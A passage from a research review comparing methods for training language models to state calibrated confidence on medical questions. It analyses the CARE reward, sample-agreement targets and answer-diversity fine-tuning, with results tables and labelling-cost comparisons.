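CARE, a training method for questions about medical images, shows how ECE can improve without better confidence. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with a reward for correctness plus a second term based on $C$, the average probability of the answer's tokens. For questions marked right or wrong, this term adds $C$ for a right answer and subtracts $0.5C$ for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is $p$, its expected value is

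$$pC-0.5(1-p)C=(1.5p-0.5)\,C$$

This reward is linear in $C$, so the model gains most by stating a probability of 100% whenever its chance of being right exceeds one third. It is a more lenient version of the "gain or lose $c$" reward and isn't a proper scoring rule.

CARE had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE of the models compared on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
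|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 0.767 | 0.202 | 0.969 |
| SLAKE (mixed images) | 0.873 | 0.115 | 0.988 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 0.689 | 0.290 | 0.979 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 97% to 99% on every benchmark, as expected from the reward. On PathVQA's open questions, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.42 over the whole training, and ECE fell by almost the same amount, from 0.82 to 0.56. The model seems to have become more accurate while remaining nearly certain of everything. Du and colleagues argue that the falling ECE shows better alignment between confidence and correctness, but an AUROC would be needed to show that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

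*Just how sure are you?* (2026) trains a model with a Brier-based loss on the confidence it states in its answers about medical images. One added term compares the model's confidence with and without disturbed images or text, and another keeps the distribution of answers stable. In a simulation where low-confidence answers went to a clinician, the method caught more errors than its baselines. This paper, too, leaves open-ended questions to future work.

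### Sampling as a teacher

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state confidence based on agreement between sampled answers. They drew ten answers to each training question, measured the agreement, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. They used this accuracy, with a little random noise, as the target confidence for training.

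The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three datasets together. The other three were new to it.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
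| MetaMedQA (clinical vignettes) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Discrimination improved everywhere, but by much less on the new subjects. ECE fell by only 5 points on the clinical questions, so a hospital can't assume that a model calibrated on general questions will also be calibrated on the hospital's questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on a second task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on comparisons alone didn't improve its stated confidence. Training on both tasks raised the AUROC on MetaMedQA to 0.79 and lowered the ECE to 0.15. The combined training brought a similar gain in stated confidence for Llama 3.1 70B but made it worse at the comparisons. Accuracy hardly changed, because each model was trained to imitate its own most common answers.

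Converting agreement to accuracy greatly improved calibration. After training on a single dataset, ECE was 0.04 to 0.08 with the conversion and 0.23 to 0.37 when the researchers used raw agreement as the target. AUROC was about the same either way.

The conversion can't distinguish consistent errors from consistently right answers. Suppose the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten on each of 1,000 training questions, and 900 of those answers are right. All 1,000 questions get a target of 90%, which matches the model's average accuracy on them but is too high for the 100 questions it always gets wrong.

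ECE got worse only on TruthfulQA, the dataset most likely to contain consistent errors because its questions invite common misconceptions. Inherited errors of this kind may be part of the reason, but ECE alone doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

### Making wrong answers vary

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) address consistent errors by training the model so that its wrong answers vary more, while leaving the semantic entropy measure unchanged. In a pilot study on reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3 8B had given identical replies in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers.

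The first method trains the model on several paraphrases of the right answer to each question. Another model call checks that the paraphrases keep the meaning. The second method trains the model on pairs of answer lists to prefer the list with varied wording over the repetitive one.

Neither method trains the model to vary the meaning of its answers, so it is surprising that they help. A plausible explanation is that when the model knows a fact, it gives that fact however it begins the answer, but when it is guessing, a different opening leads to a different guess. Li and colleagues found that the training increased disagreement in meaning between answers mainly on questions the model got wrong.

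The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of general questions. Across the nine combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.71 before training and 0.76 after training with both methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on one right answer per question reached 0.74, so about half of the gain came from fine-tuning itself. In two of the nine cases, ordinary fine-tuning did better than training on paraphrases.

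The method would need care in medicine because more varied wording makes the grouping step more likely to put correct answers with the same meaning in different groups. It would also miss an error that the model repeats under every wording.

### Labels, running costs and clinical evidence

The training methods differ in who has to supply the marks, and in what a hospital pays each time the model answers.

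| Method | Marks needed for training | Extra work per answer | Closest evidence to clinical free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic or Brier reward on confidence | Right or wrong for each answer | A few tokens, or a written analysis in RLCR | Medical multiple-choice questions |
| ConRad | Reference reports and an automatic judge | A few tokens | Chest X-ray reports, 50 of them rated by people |
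| Diagnostic agent | Diagnoses from patient records | A few tokens at each step | Patient records, with four possible diagnoses |
| Imitating sample agreement | Repeated samples, and graded answers for the conversion | A few tokens | Clinical vignettes |
| Making wrong answers vary | Right answers and paraphrases | About ten samples and grouping | None |
| Trained probe | The same marks as a scoring rule | Almost none, but needs hidden states | Chest X-ray reports |

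Training a model to imitate sample agreement may require the fewest expert-graded answers. Ten samples give only ten possible levels of agreement, so a hospital could estimate the accuracy at each level from a few hundred graded answers and apply those estimates to thousands of ungraded questions. The method also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, so a hospital that rents its model could use it if the vendor offers fine-tuning.

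Training with a scoring rule requires a grade for every answer, but because consistent errors are graded as wrong, it has a better chance of lowering the model's confidence in them. To test this directly, researchers could find questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, leave them out of training, and check whether its stated confidence is lower on them than on questions it consistently gets right.

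Free-text answers are hard to grade automatically. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) use a standard medical vocabulary to give an answer partial credit for the medical concepts it shares with the reference. They used this grade to train answers rather than confidence, but a scoring rule for confidence could use it too. It should detect a wrong drug more reliably than word overlap does, though probably not a wrong dose of the right drug. They also use a language model to judge safety and evidence, which brings back the risk that the judge repeats the mistake of the model it is grading.

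Having physicians mark a fixed set of answers once looks feasible at ConRad's scale. One physician could mark 3,000 training reports in 150 hours at three minutes each, and the model's stated confidence would then predict a physician's verdict instead of a GREEN score. Marking whole reports as acceptable or not would give this model little to learn from, because nearly all of them would fail. Marking individual sentences would give a better mix of correct and incorrect examples, and the resulting confidence scores would show a radiologist which sentences to check.
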